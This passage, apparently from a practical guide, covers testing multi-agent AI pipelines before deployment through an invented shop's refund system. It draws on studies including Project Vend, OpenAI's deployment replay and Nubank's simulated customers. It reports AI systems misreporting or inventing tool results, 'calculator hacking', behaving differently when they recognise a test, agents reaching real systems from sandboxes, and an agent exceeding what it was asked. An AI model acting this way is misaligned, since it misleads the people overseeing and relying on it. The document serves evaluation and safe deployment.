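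Of the 433 systems studied, 265 needed to keep information from one request to the next. An ordinary restart would erase that information in 99 of the 265 (37.4%), and replacing the container would erase it in 110 (41.5%). Of 56 systems that paused for human input, 23 would lose the paused run in a restart. Of 61 systems that ran agents in the background, 54 could not resume interrupted work.

The figures on paused runs matter most for a pilot. Suppose a refund request reaches the invented shop on Friday evening and waits for an employee to approve it on Monday. On Sunday, an engineer installs an update that restarts the system, and the request is lost. The employee sees an empty queue, and the customer hears nothing. The shop added the approval step as a safeguard, but the wait for approval exposes the request to the restart. This didn't happen in the sandbox because the tester approved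 each refund within minutes and nobody updated the software in between.

To test whether these problems occur in practice, Mastouri and colleagues ran 12 of the systems and deliberately interrupted them. Of the 16 failures they had predicted from the code, 14 occurred. The other two were predicted for a single project, whose published software contained safeguards missing from its public code. The predicted successes also occurred in all seven cases with a clear result. Every system used the same model, so differences between models cannot explain the results.

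The interruptions also produced a version of the double refund, because a system that resumed an interrupted run repeated the step it had been working on. In one system, the researchers stopped the run after it had performed an outside action, then resent the request, and the action happened twice. Developers of five projects had fixed this kind of fault with a request key or a similar device. Across all the faults, though, only two thirds of 122 repairs provided the full guarantee.

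The sample consists of public projects that at least ten users have "starred", or bookmarked, on the code-sharing site GitHub. Some may be demonstrations that nobody relies on, and a company with experienced operations staff might do much better. The 12 test systems show that the failures can happen, but are not evidence of how often they do. Still, restarting the software while a refund awaits approval is an easy test, and the invented shop should run it before the system handles real customers' requests.

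### Live permissions and hidden connections

A simple mock tool accepts whatever an agent sends, but a live system may reject it. Suppose the payment service rejects a customer's £40 refund because her card has expired. If the payment agent can also issue store credit, it may give her that instead and close the request, although she asked for money. The agent had the same permission in the sandbox but no reason to use it, because refunds there never failed.

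Live permissions can also be broader than those in the test. The shop might connect its pipeline with a staff member's access key that also allows changes to customers' addresses. A sandbox test with a single mock refund function would not show how the agents use the key's other permissions.

A sandbox may be connected to the outside world without its owners knowing. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that agents being tested had reached real organisations' systems. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic's July disclosure covered three organisations and misconfigured tests dating back to April.

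A much more mundane version could happen in the invented shop if the developers copied the order database into the sandbox along with the settings for sending email. The agents would then process 500 invented complaints and email 500 real customers about refunds they never requested. The developers could prevent this by replacing the customers' addresses, using access keys that do not work on live systems, and blocking outgoing connections. They should also try to send something out themselves, since settings that look right may not work.

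### A simulated shop and a real one

Researchers rarely run a similar task both in simulation and in live use, but Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI safety, has done so with a small shop. The company began with a simulation, which *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) describes. An agent starts with $500, pays a fee of $2 a day and tries to run a vending machine at a profit. It orders stock by email and sets the prices, while a second agent stands in for the person who fills the machine.

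A language model writes the suppliers' emails, using some real information about what each supplier sells. A formula simulates only the customers' purchases, so customers cannot ask for a discount. For each product, a model estimates a typical price, normal sales and how strongly sales respond to price. A program then uses these estimates to calculate each day's sales, adjusting for the weather, the day of the week and the variety on offer.

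Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished five runs with an average of $2,217.93 in cash and stock, compared with $844.05 for one person who tried the task for five hours. But every model had runs that went badly wrong. In Sonnet's shortest run, the agent treated its orders as delivered before they had arrived, and told the second agent to stock goods that were not there. It then decided to close the business, and tried to contact the FBI when the daily fee continued. Backlund and Petersson found no clear connection between such breakdowns and when the context window filled up, so a larger window might not prevent them.

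In Project Vend, a 2025 experiment, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, and the shop lost money. Staff talked the agent into discounts and free items through the office messaging system. The agent sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, turned down $100 for soft drinks that cost $15 online, and for a time told customers to pay into an account it had made up. After an employee questioned the discounts, it announced it would end them, but within days it was offering them again.

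In PYMNTS's *AI Agents Do Well in Simulations, Falter in Real-World Shopkeeping Test*, Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs says the biggest reason for the difference between the simulated and real-world results was that human customers could interact with the agent. He is probably right, but the two tests differed in several other ways.

| | Vending-Bench | Project Vend, first phase |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Several, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude Sonnet 3.7 |
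| Customers | A formula | Anthropic staff, who could message the agent |
| Suppliers | Emails from a language model | Andon Labs, without the agent's knowledge |
| Number of runs | Five for each model | One |
| Outcome | An average of $2,217.93 for the best model | A loss |

There are too many differences to tell how much of the decline came from live use itself. The customers were staff at an AI company who immediately tried to make the agent misbehave, so in that respect the shop was a harsher test than most. It was gentler in other ways. For example, the agent's email tool could not send real emails, so part of the live shop was still a mock.

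The second phase is more relevant to pipelines because it added more agents. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a chief executive agent meant to make the shopkeeper more disciplined. Discounts fell by about 80% and free items halved. But the chief executive tripled the number of refunds and doubled store credits, both of which cost the shop the full price of an item. It approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment as it denied. Anthropic notes that the two agents ran on the same model and shared many weaknesses. They also sometimes spent the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence", which a test of a few minutes would probably not have revealed.

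The shop did improve, and loss-making weeks became rare. Anthropic credits newer models, better tools and especially a procedure that made the shopkeeper check prices and delivery times before quoting them. A third agent, which designed and ordered custom clothing, also worked well, perhaps because its job was clearly separate. Anthropic made these changes while the shop was running, so the results cannot show how much each one contributed. The staff who were its customers also grew tired of pressing for discounts, which made the agent look more resistant than it was. Anthropic eventually handed the system to reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* for a fresh attempt.

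A simulation can include customers who haggle, but Andon Labs' original one did not, and it took a live shop to show how much they mattered. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, the later Vending-Bench 2 covers a full simulated year and draws on live deployments to add difficulties such as adversarial suppliers and delays. *AutoVend* (2026) describes a further version in which several agents compete, each with its own machine.

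Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, reports that the office experiment led to AI-run stores and cafés within a year. Petersson (2026), in the conference talk *Vending-Bench* (which shares its title with the paper), shows how the operating histories of such businesses can become repeatable tests.

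## Simulation and replay before anything goes live

Andon Labs had to invent its simulated customers, but a company with real customers can build a more realistic test by replaying old cases through a new pipeline to estimate how often it will fail. OpenAI and the Brazilian digital bank Nubank have each compared such estimates with results in live use. Neither studied a multi-agent pipeline, since OpenAI tested chat models and a coding agent and Nubank tested customer-service agents, but their results give some idea of how far a simulated failure rate can be from the real one.

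### Testing from the email to the payment

Each test of the invented refund pipeline should start with a customer's email and end with a check of what the mock payment service recorded. Developers who tested the decision agent on ready-made forms would miss the mistake in the coat refund, because it was in the form. Reid and colleagues recommend simulating the agents exactly as the organisation will deploy them, along with their guardrails, shared databases and the software that carries their messages. An agent with a new tool or a reworded prompt is effectively a different agent. They also suggest testing reworded prompts that keep the same meaning. If the shop's error rate doubles when "check the order" becomes "look at the order", a good score with the original wording is a weak reason to launch.

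The developers should decide what counts as a failure before they see any results. For a refund, they can check the payment record, rather than rely on the agents' reports, to see whether the right customer received the right amount exactly once. Detecting other failures, such as a misleading reply to a customer, requires reading the replies. A language model can read thousands of them, but Reid and colleagues advise comparing its judgements with people's on a sample, and repeating the comparison whenever the pipeline or the judging model changes.

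A language model can respond differently to the same input, so each test should run several times from the same starting point. If the intake agent guesses an order number in 3 of 10 runs on the email about the lamp, a developer who ran the test only once would have had a 70% chance of missing the problem. The shop also needs to test a wide range of cases, because repeated runs on one email don't show how the agent handles others.

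### Faults at the real rate, and faults on purpose

Mock tools should return data in the same format as the real ones, including the blank fields, conflicting dates and error messages that appear in the shop's logs. The logs also show how often each fault occurs. If the payment service times out on one refund in 500, the mock can do the same.

The shop can also deliberately cause faults far more often than they would normally happen. Reid and colleagues consider this a better way to explore rare failures than repeating ordinary runs many times. A tester might cut off messages between agents, make a tool unavailable or add an agent that malfunctions. In their example, a manufacturer's forecasting agent reads "10.5K" as "105K". They would plant that error in a sandbox, add up the cost of the extra materials, overtime and transport, and time how long a manager takes to trace the problem to its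 source. The shop could plant a form that says "six glasses, broken" and see whether any later agent questions it.

Results from tests with these deliberate faults need to be counted separately. Suppose the payment service times out in half of the shop's test refunds, and 4% of all the test refunds are paid twice. This implies that 8% of timeouts lead to a double payment. If timeouts affect one live refund in 500, the forecast is 0.016% (8% of 0.2%) rather than 4%, or about six of the shop's 40,000 refunds a month. This assumes that the agents respond to a timeout the same way whether timeouts are common or rare.

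### Replaying recorded cases

The shop also has thousands of old emails that its staff have dealt with. Replaying these tests the new pipeline on the untidy emails that customers really write, without anyone having to invent them. The shop can compare the results with the staff's decisions, although staff make mistakes too.

The order records have to look as they did when the email arrived. The kettle order is now marked as refunded, so a pipeline that read today's record would be right to refuse the customer. The shop therefore needs a copy of each record from that time, or a log of changes it can use to rebuild one.

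A recording is also less useful once the new pipeline does something the staff member didn't. If the decision agent asks for a photograph and the staff member did not, the record contains no reply. The shop can stop the replay and have an employee judge whether the request was reasonable. It can also have a language model play the customer, but the rest of the test then depends on how well the model imitates one. A shadow run lacks the reply too, because the customer never sees the new pipeline's question.

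### What OpenAI forecast

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI avoided most of this problem by replaying one reply at a time. They took random samples of real ChatGPT conversations and cut each one off after a user message. A newer model wrote the next reply, and another language model, with fixed instructions, labelled it for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including harassment, invented tool results and false claims to be working in the background. The share of replies with a given label was the forecast rate for that behaviour. After the newer model's release, the researchers used the same instructions to label its real conversations and compared the actual rates with the forecasts.

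The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. It left out business accounts and conversations with attached files. The researchers made the forecasts for GPT-5.4 before seeing its live results, but reconstructed the forecasts for earlier models afterwards. Early experiments with simulating several turns of conversation instead of one showed no meaningful improvement.

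They compared replay with an older kind of test, a collection of real prompts that had previously led models to misbehave. When the real rate of a behaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, replay correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall in 92% of cases (12 of 13), compared with 54% (7 of 13) for the older tests. This comparison includes only the nine kinds of disallowed content for which older tests exist. Across all 20 behaviours, replay correctly predicted the direction of 84% of such changes.

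The gap between 92% and 54% makes the older tests look a little worse than they were. Three of their six misses concerned extremist content, where they found no failures in either the old or the new model and so predicted no change. When they did predict a rise or fall, they were right in 7 of 10 cases.

Replay also gave useful estimates of the rates themselves, mostly within a factor of 2 to 5 of the real ones. OpenAI's announcement, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), gives a median error of a factor of 1.5. If the real rate were 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 7 in 100,000.

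### Losing to a forecast of no change

A much simpler forecast is that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the last one. Williams and colleagues had publicly registered a prediction that replay would beat this forecast for GPT-5.4. Replay was more accurate for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse.

The score measures how surprising the real results are if the forecast is right. If *K* of *N* replies show a behaviour and the forecast rate was *p*, the penalty is −[*K* log *p* + (*N* − *K*) log(1 − *p*)] / *N*. The penalty is lowest when *p* equals the observed rate, and an error usually raises it more when the behaviour is common. A few behaviours therefore had a large effect on the average, including the first three in this table (rates are per 100,000 replies).

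| Behaviour | Previous model's real rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Presenting made-up facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |

Replay anticipated that invented tool results would triple, which a forecast of no change from the previous model could not do. But it also predicted that made-up facts would halve, and they became more common. Replay would have had the lower average error if not for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a web browser tool as a calculator while appearing to do a search. The real rate of calculator hacking was 21 times replay's forecast, but only about three times the previous model's rate.

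Williams and colleagues point out that replay did better on the larger changes, which matter most. It beat the forecast of no change for eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only three of the nine that changed less. This is a reasonable defence, but nobody knows before release which behaviours will change. The errors in the table show why it is hard for a team to decide whether to believe a sharp rise that replay predicts. Such a prediction is best treated as a reason to investigate, even if the previous rate is often the better estimate.

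Replay estimated rates more accurately than the older tests for six of nine behaviours, a difference that was just statistically significant (p = 0.047). However, the researchers do not treat this as confirmation that replay is better, because they corrected a mistake in their analysis after seeing the results.

### Unrealistic environments and changed usage

A replay's results can differ from live behaviour because the test environment differs from the live one, or because users have started asking for different things. To separate the two causes, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own release and compared the results with its live behaviour. Because the model and the conversations were the same, any difference came from the environment. They then compared this replay with the original one, which used conversations from the previous model's release. Both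 replays ran in the same environment, so any difference between them came from the conversations.

The environment caused most of the largest errors. If it had been perfect, the worst forecast would still have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was generating replies with different software from the live service, which they have since fixed.

Once its pipeline has been live for a while, the invented shop could run the same check by replaying the current version on cases that version has already handled. If the pipeline paid 0.5% of customers the wrong amount in live use but only 0.1% in the replay, something is missing from the test environment, and the shop should find it before relying on a replay of the next version.

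Changes in usage were a smaller problem in this study, but all the models were of the same kind and were released within a few months of each other. When OpenAI used replay again before releasing GPT-5.5, it cautioned that the results reflect a particular point in time. Williams and colleagues found that rates often varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models, and they suggest using the most recent conversations.

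Older cases can still be better than none. The researchers also replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Estimates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's own recent data. Replaying WildChat conversations identified the better of two models for a given behaviour 63.9% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. A company with no suitable records might therefore learn something from another organisation's, although the study tested this only for chat.

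### When a model can recognise a test

A model that recognises it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, may behave differently from how it would in live use. This matters most for behaviour that a model might avoid when it expects someone to check, such as claiming to have finished work it has not done, and less for plain mistakes such as misreading a date.

Williams and colleagues gave complete records of GPT-5.2's work to a separate copy of the same model and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. The copy labelled 98.9% to 100% of traditional test runs as tests, depending on the kind of test, but only 5.4% of real conversations. According to OpenAI, it labelled 5.1% of replayed conversations as tests.

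Much of this recognition came from obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or requests for a file called "solution.py", which often appear in traditional tests. Most of the real conversations that the copy mistook for tests came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

A model may also be able to recognise a test without thinking about it during the task, so the researchers searched GPT-5.2's written reasoning for statements that it was being tested for good behaviour. These appeared in 1.2% to 26.8% of runs in the two groups of tests designed to measure such behaviour, and in 0.018% of real conversations. Reasoning about any kind of oversight, such as what a grader might want, appeared in 62% to 76% of the same test runs and in 0.12% of real conversations. On all three measures, rates in replayed conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real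 ones.

Replay does not remove every clue that a model is being tested. A commenter on the forum version of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* notes that models sometimes mention being tested when a tool returns an error or a file has changed unexpectedly, in live use as well as in simulation. The commenter thinks this explains why replays without simulated tools aroused slightly less suspicion than real conversations. If so, a low rate of suspicion can partly reflect a test environment with fewer of these faults than live use. Because faults can prompt suspicion, the invented shop has another reason to keep its deliberate ones out of the runs it uses for forecasts.

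Newer models may be harder to test. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, ran early tests of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. The newsletter Transformer reported that Apollo found so much evaluation awareness that it did not regard low rates of misbehaviour in its tests as substantial evidence either way. OpenAI acknowledges that evaluation awareness limits what it can conclude from its own alignment tests of the model. The 5.1% figure comes from a much older model, so a company that uses a newer one should not assume that the model will mistake its replays for real use.

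The shop can at least avoid obvious clues that the run is a test. If every test customer is called "Test User" and every order costs £10.00, an agent has plenty of evidence that no real money is at stake. Replayed emails and realistic order records would remove most of that evidence.

### A language model in place of the tools

Agents are harder to replay than chat models because one task can involve hundreds of tool calls, and each call may depend on the last. Rebuilding every connected system is often impractical, and letting an unreleased model act on the live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had a language model write the tools' responses.

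They tried this tool simulator on about 120,000 runs by OpenAI employees using Codex, the company's coding agent. The simulator could look up what the tools had returned in the original run, including any errors. It had a copy of the code from the time of that run and could run commands on it. It could also search a database of past tool calls and had read-only access to network services.

To measure realism, the researchers showed another model the start of a run with two endings, one real and one simulated, and asked which was real. If the simulator were perfect, the model would pick the simulated ending half the time. It did so 11.6% of the time when the simulator lacked the extra information and 49.5% of the time when the simulator had all of it. GPT-5.4 also misbehaved at similar rates in real and simulated runs.

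This is encouraging, but a realistic response can still be wrong. For example, a simulated payment service might confirm a refund that the real one would reject. The simulator and the model that judged it were both based on GPT-5.4, so the judge may have missed some of the simulator's mistakes. The researchers also used only runs with complete code available. The original run is less helpful when a new model takes a very different route.

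The invented shop probably doesn't need a language model to imitate its payment service, because a short program that keeps a list of payments would count them more reliably. A language model would be more useful for the parts of the test that involve free text, such as a customer's reply to a request for a photograph.

OpenAI has continued to use such simulations. Its *Safety overview* (2026) reports that, in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI published this on the day of Astra's release, before it could compare the result with public use.

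### Synthetic customers at Nubank

Nubank used a language model to play the customers as well. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes how the bank tested agents that answer questions about bank cards, send replacements and update delivery addresses. The bank used Snowglobe, a commercial simulator from Guardrails AI. Two of the paper's authors work for Guardrails AI, so the vendor helped evaluate its own product.

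Snowglobe simulates customers with different problems and ways of writing. Each one reacts to what the agent says, so the conversation can go in directions not found in any recording. When the agent calls a tool, Snowglobe intercepts the call and returns an answer consistent with the customer's story and any earlier answers. For example, if the agent checks on a card that is in the post and then checks again, the card should still be in the post unless something has happened in between.

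Alcobaça and colleagues checked the simulator by comparing 250 simulated conversations with 1,000 real ones for each of four versions of the bank's card-delivery agent. They also built a simpler simulator from two prompted language models, one simulating the customer and one simulating the tools. Another model checked every conversation for five kinds of failure. The table gives the average failure rate across the five.

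| Version | Real customers | Snowglobe | Simpler simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.8% | 33.1% | 45.3% |
| 2 | 43.7% | 55.6% | 43.2% |
| 3 | 36.3% | 33.8% | 37.9% |
| 4 | 29.7% | 30.3% | 45.7% |

Snowglobe correctly identified the best and worst versions. The simpler simulator ranked version 4 last when it was actually the best, so a team that relied on it might have rejected its best agent. Snowglobe was less accurate in estimating the size of changes. It showed failures rising by 22.5 percentage points from version 1 to version 2, when the real increase was 2.9 points.

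The paper describes the correlation between simulated and real scores (0.74) as high, but it is based on only four versions. Snowglobe ordered five of the six pairs of versions correctly. Four of the 24 possible rankings get at least five pairs right, so a random ranking would have a one in six chance of doing at least as well as Snowglobe's.

The simulated customers also wrote a median of 111 words per conversation, compared with 19 for real customers, and took six turns rather than three. This could hide problems, because a customer who explains everything is easier to help than one who writes "card not here".

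Despite these differences, the simulator was useful for choosing between candidate versions. Alcobaça and colleagues recommend that, before running a simulation, developers write down what each change should improve and what result would justify a live test. The developers then test the old and new versions with the same simulator settings and checks. For the bank's broader card-management agent, the first version transferred customers to human staff unnecessarily in 22.4% of simulated conversations. Two attempts to improve the instructions by hand raised this to 34.0%, which the bank learned without having to try those versions on customers. A revision based on simulated examples reduced it to 16.0%.

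### What the live tests add

Nubank then ran live A/B tests, giving different customers different versions. The share of customers who finished without asking for a person was 4.9 percentage points higher with the card-management agent than with the older card-delivery agent. A satisfaction score, the percentage of customers who would recommend the service minus the percentage who would not, rose by 36.69 points.

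In a second project, the bank simulated over 16,000 conversations to compare 29 configurations of open-weight models. It chose Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, although this model failed the check for retrieving status information in 35.2% of simulated conversations, compared with 2.4% for the existing model. Developers adjusted its instructions to reduce these failures before the live test. The share of customers who finished without asking for a person then rose by 8.82 percentage points, with no statistically significant change in satisfaction.

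The live tests are good evidence that Nubank's new agents were better than the ones they replaced, but weaker evidence that the simulator helped, because neither test included a comparable new agent that the bank had developed without it. The card-management agent also handles more kinds of request than its predecessor, which may account for some of the first improvement. Only candidates that did well in simulation reached customers, so the bank cannot know whether it rejected a good one.

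Developers also worked faster, taking 4.4 days per version instead of 21.2. This comparison has a similar weakness, since the faster versions were of the later agent and the team had gained experience by then.

The simulation stops at what Alcobaça and colleagues call the tool boundary. It shows whether an agent requests a replacement card at the right moment, but not whether the bank's software would issue one, how long that would take, or what else it would change. For the invented shop, the simulation could not reveal the refund paid twice, however realistic the synthetic customers are. The shop would have to test the payment connection separately, ideally on a test version of the real service.

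### Choosing a safety factor

Both studies found gaps between simulated and real rates, so the shop should not plan around its simulated rate alone. It can multiply that rate by a safety factor, as Reid and colleagues suggest. The factor should be small for a well-tested simulation of a simple environment and larger for a complex one, but Reid and colleagues do not recommend particular values.

OpenAI's results offer a rough way to choose one. For each of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4, we can calculate whether the real rate would have stayed within *n* times the forecast.

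| Safety factor *n* | Real rate within *p* × *n* |
|---|---|
| 1 | 8 of 20 behaviours |
| 2 | 15 of 20 |
| 3 | 17 of 20 |
| 4 | 19 of 20 |
| 21 | 20 of 20 |

Suppose the invented shop replays 2,000 emails and finds four wrong refunds, a rate of 0.2%. At 50,000 requests a month, that would be 100 wrong refunds. With a safety factor of 4, the shop would plan for 0.8%, or 400 a month. With a factor of 21, it would plan for 4.2%, or 2,100.

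The choice between the two factors matters less for a pilot. Among 500 requests, they give about 4 and 21 wrong refunds, and an employee who checks every refund should catch many of them. A shop could reasonably start a pilot on either assumption, but it would want much better evidence before risking 2,100 wrong refunds a month.

A factor of 4 is probably too low for this pipeline. OpenAI's forecasts came from single replies to real messages, and the researchers had an enormous amount of data. The shop's three agents pass work to one another, so a small difference between the test and live use can affect the first agent's output and then everything built on it. Nubank's average failure rates in simulation were closer to the real ones, which were at most 1.23 times as high, but averages over several common failures tend to be steadier than the rate of one rare failure. Neither study shows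 what *n* should be for a chain of agents.

The method also fails when the simulated failure rate is high or zero. If 30% of simulated cases fail, a factor of 4 gives an impossible 120%. If none fail, any factor gives zero, although the failure may simply be too rare to appear in the sample. OpenAI does not expect its method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, and a sample of 2,000 emails can miss failures that are much more common than that. A safety factor also cannot account for something the simulation leaves out, such as a member of staff who refunds the same customer by phone.

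The shop can gradually replace a borrowed factor with its own. Before the pilot, it should write down a forecast for each kind of failure, including wrong amounts, double payments and customers wrongly refused. It should also record exactly how it will count them, because a change in the definition could look like a change in the agents. Williams and colleagues did this publicly, which helped keep the comparison fair. They later found that they had recorded the previous model's rate of made-up facts as 74 per 100,000 when it was 268. The error favoured their own method, and they published the effect of correcting it.

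If the shop forecasts a wrong-refund rate of 0.2% and later finds a rate of 0.5%, its measured factor for that failure is 2.5. It might use a somewhat higher factor for the next version, since this is only one comparison. It should also keep a separate factor for each kind of failure. At OpenAI, the same replay estimated the rate of invented tool results almost exactly but underestimated calculator hacking by a factor of 21.

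## Setting up a pilot in stages

The invented shop now has a forecast of how often its pipeline will fail. Before the agents handle live requests, the shop must decide which requests to include, what data the agents may read, what they may do, what to compare them with, who can stop them, and what results would justify giving them more freedom. It can then extend that freedom in steps. Most published guidance on these steps comes from vendors and governments and has few experiments behind it.

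### Which requests to include

A random sample shows how often the pipeline fails on ordinary work. The shop's software could pick 1 in 125 incoming requests, or 400 a month. Employees should not choose the requests, because they will probably pick emails that look easy for a computer. The shop can then add 100 requests that are likely to cause trouble, such as emails with no order number or orders with two delivery dates.

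The shop should count the two groups separately. Suppose the pipeline makes the wrong decision on 4 of the 400 random requests and 12 of the 100 hard ones. The combined error rate of 3.2% means little, because it depends on how many hard requests the shop added. The random sample gives an estimated error rate of 1%, and the hard requests show what kinds of mistakes the pipeline makes. If the pilot excludes refunds above £50, even the random sample provides no evidence about how the pipeline would handle a refund for a £90 coat.

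Many organisations begin with their own employees. For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2026), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams that run agents and surveyed 306 people who build them, 86 of whom described agents in production or in a pilot. About half of those agents (52%) mainly served employees. The interviewed teams said that mistakes there do less harm and that people are on hand to catch them. The shop could start with refund requests from its own staff, which would expose obvious faults. But staff know the returns policy and probably write clearer emails than customers do, so the error rate would be a poor guide to how the pipeline would do with customers.

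### What data the agents may read

A pilot on real requests uses real names, addresses and order histories. In the survey by Pan and colleagues, 69% of the deployed agents retrieved confidential data. Interviewed teams handled privacy with contracts that forbid the model's provider to train on the data.

Under EU and UK data-protection law, the shop needs a legal basis for each use of personal data, even if it has a contract with the provider. Consent is only one option. Processing a customer's own refund request may fall under the shop's contract with her. That argument is weaker for a shadow run, because she doesn't need the test to get her refund. The shop would more likely rely on a legitimate interest in testing its software, which it must weigh against its customers' interests. It should get legal advice before the shadow run, because the test uses customers' data even if it never contacts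 them.

The shop can reduce the problem by giving the agents less personal data. None of them needs a date of birth, and ordinary software can remove card numbers before an agent reads an email. It is harder to remove details that customers volunteer, such as a medical reason for returning a mattress or a neighbour's phone number. Traces copy whatever personal data the agents read, so they need a deletion date too. The shop should remove the same data in full use as in the pilot, because otherwise the agents will read emails that differ from the ones they were tested on.

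### Permissions and caps

In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, which recommends that organisations give each agent its own identity and only the tools and data its task requires. As a rule of thumb, people should not be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves. In the shop, the intake agent would read customer accounts, the decision agent would read orders and the policy, and the payment agent would create refunds but could not change an address or issue store credit. If each agent has its own access key, the shop can see which agent acted and can cancel one key without disabling the others.

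The payment agent also needs caps. A limit of £50 per refund restricts the cost of one mistake, but it would not have stopped the 27 repeated payments of £40. To prevent that, the shop needs to limit the number of refunds as well, for example to one per item and 25 a day. Combined with the £50 limit, the daily cap would keep a day's losses to £1,250. A daily cap is particularly useful because it limits losses even from failures that nobody predicted.

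The third consideration is whether the shop can undo a mistake. It cannot easily take back money it has paid to a customer's card, but it can hold each refund for 24 hours so that an employee has time to cancel it. The payment software should then reread the order before it pays. The shop can correct a wrongful refusal by paying later, but only if it finds out about the mistake, and some customers will give up without complaining. During the pilot, the pipeline could therefore approve refunds itself and pass every proposed refusal to an employee.

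Rajah & Tann Asia's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI Updated with Case Studies* (2026), a law firm's summary of IMDA's May update, describes a similar way of sorting actions at Dayos, a company that automates office work. Its agent for internal IT requests resets passwords by itself, and the company audits the resets every two weeks. For moderately serious problems that are only partly reversible, the agent proposes a fix and waits for approval. It cannot change permissions. The principle is sound, but password resets may not belong in the lowest tier, because an attacker who obtained one might take over an account.

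### What to compare the pipeline with

If the pipeline gets 1% of refunds wrong, the shop cannot tell whether that is good unless it knows how often its staff get them wrong. Yet only 39% of the deployed agents in the survey by Pan and colleagues had been compared with existing software or human work, and 26% of respondents said that no meaningful baseline existed. One interviewed team had replaced a mix of people and software in a human resources department, so it was hard to say what to compare the agent with.

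The shop should judge its staff's work in the same way and use it as the baseline. A second employee can review both sets of decisions without knowing which came from the pipeline. If the shop instead assumes the staff's decisions are correct, every disagreement will count against the pipeline, even when the employee was wrong. Both sets should also come from the same weeks, because requests after Christmas may be harder than those in March.

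A single agent with the same tools is also worth trying, since Kim and colleagues found that a team often does no better than one agent. A shadow run makes this comparison easy, because several versions can work on the same requests without affecting customers.

Satisfaction among people who already use agents is a poor substitute for such a comparison. In the survey, 83% of the practitioners who had evaluated alternatives preferred agents to other software or human work. But they were all using agents, so the figure excludes anyone who compared the options and chose something else.

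### Who can stop the pipeline

Everyone who approves refunds should be able to pause the pipeline, and the shop should name one manager who can restart it. Ordinary code should enforce the pause, for example by making the payment software reject every refund from the pipeline. Telling an agent to stop is less reliable, as Summer Yue found with her inbox. The shop also needs a list of unfinished requests so that employees can take them over.

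AWS's *AGENTOPS02-BP03 Implement agent behavior versioning and rollback capabilities* advises teams to name a known good version and to be able to restore it within five minutes. This need not be the previous version, which may have run for only an hour. AWS also recommends rehearsing the rollback every quarter.

A first pilot has no earlier version to return to, so the shop has to fall back on its staff. They can easily take over 17 requests a day, but at full volume the pipeline would handle almost 1,700, and the employees who used to do the work may have left. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the May update warns that this loss of knowledge could leave an organisation unable to do critical work by hand when its agents fail. The shop could permanently leave a small random share of requests with its staff, which would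 keep them in practice and provide a continuing baseline.

### Conditions written down in advance

A stage gate is easier to enforce if the team writes it down before seeing any results. After two months of work, a team that hoped for an error rate of 1% and measured 1.2% will easily find reasons why the limit was too strict.

AWS's *AGENTOPS03-BP02 Implement CI/CD pipelines tailored to agentic system deployment* recommends automatically blocking a release that misses thresholds on measures such as completed tasks, invented facts and the choice of tools. AWS suggests setting the thresholds at the agent's current performance and tightening them as its record improves. This guards against a new version being worse than the last, but it doesn't show that the last one was good enough. In a first pilot, the staff's error rate is a better starting point.

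The gate should also concern the final result, because all three agents could meet their own thresholds and still refund a coat instead of a lamp. Before it lets the pipeline pay small refunds without approval, the shop might require that:

- the pipeline has paid no customer twice;
- its wrong refunds and wrong refusals are no more common than the staff's, before any employee corrects them;
- employees have stopped the pipeline in a rehearsal and finished its outstanding requests.

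The shop should also decide what would make it remove a permission. It should consider how many requests each figure is based on, since a month without a double payment proves little if the pipeline made only a few payments.

### The ladder of autonomy

An organisation can introduce agents in steps, from writing reports to acting alone. GitHub's *Safe Rollout* describes such steps for automated work on its platform. The table shows a six-step version for the refund pipeline.

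| Step | What happens to a request | What the step can reveal | What it cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report only | The agents summarise it, and an employee handles it as usual | Misread emails and missing records | Whether the pipeline would choose the right refund |
| Proposed actions | The pipeline suggests a refund, and an employee decides and pays | Bad decisions and unclear explanations | What the employee would have decided without the suggestion |
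| Shadow run | The pipeline works through it, but its refund is only recorded, and an employee handles the request separately | Disagreements with staff, and behaviour at full volume | What the pipeline's actions would have caused |
| Actions after approval | The pipeline pays once an employee agrees | Payment faults and customers' reactions | How the pipeline behaves without an approver |
| Canary release | The pipeline pays refunds on a small share of requests without approval | Failures that the approver was preventing | Problems that appear only at high volume |
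| Wider autonomous use | The pipeline handles most requests | The effects of volume, and of customers learning how it behaves | How well staff would have done, unless they still handle some requests |

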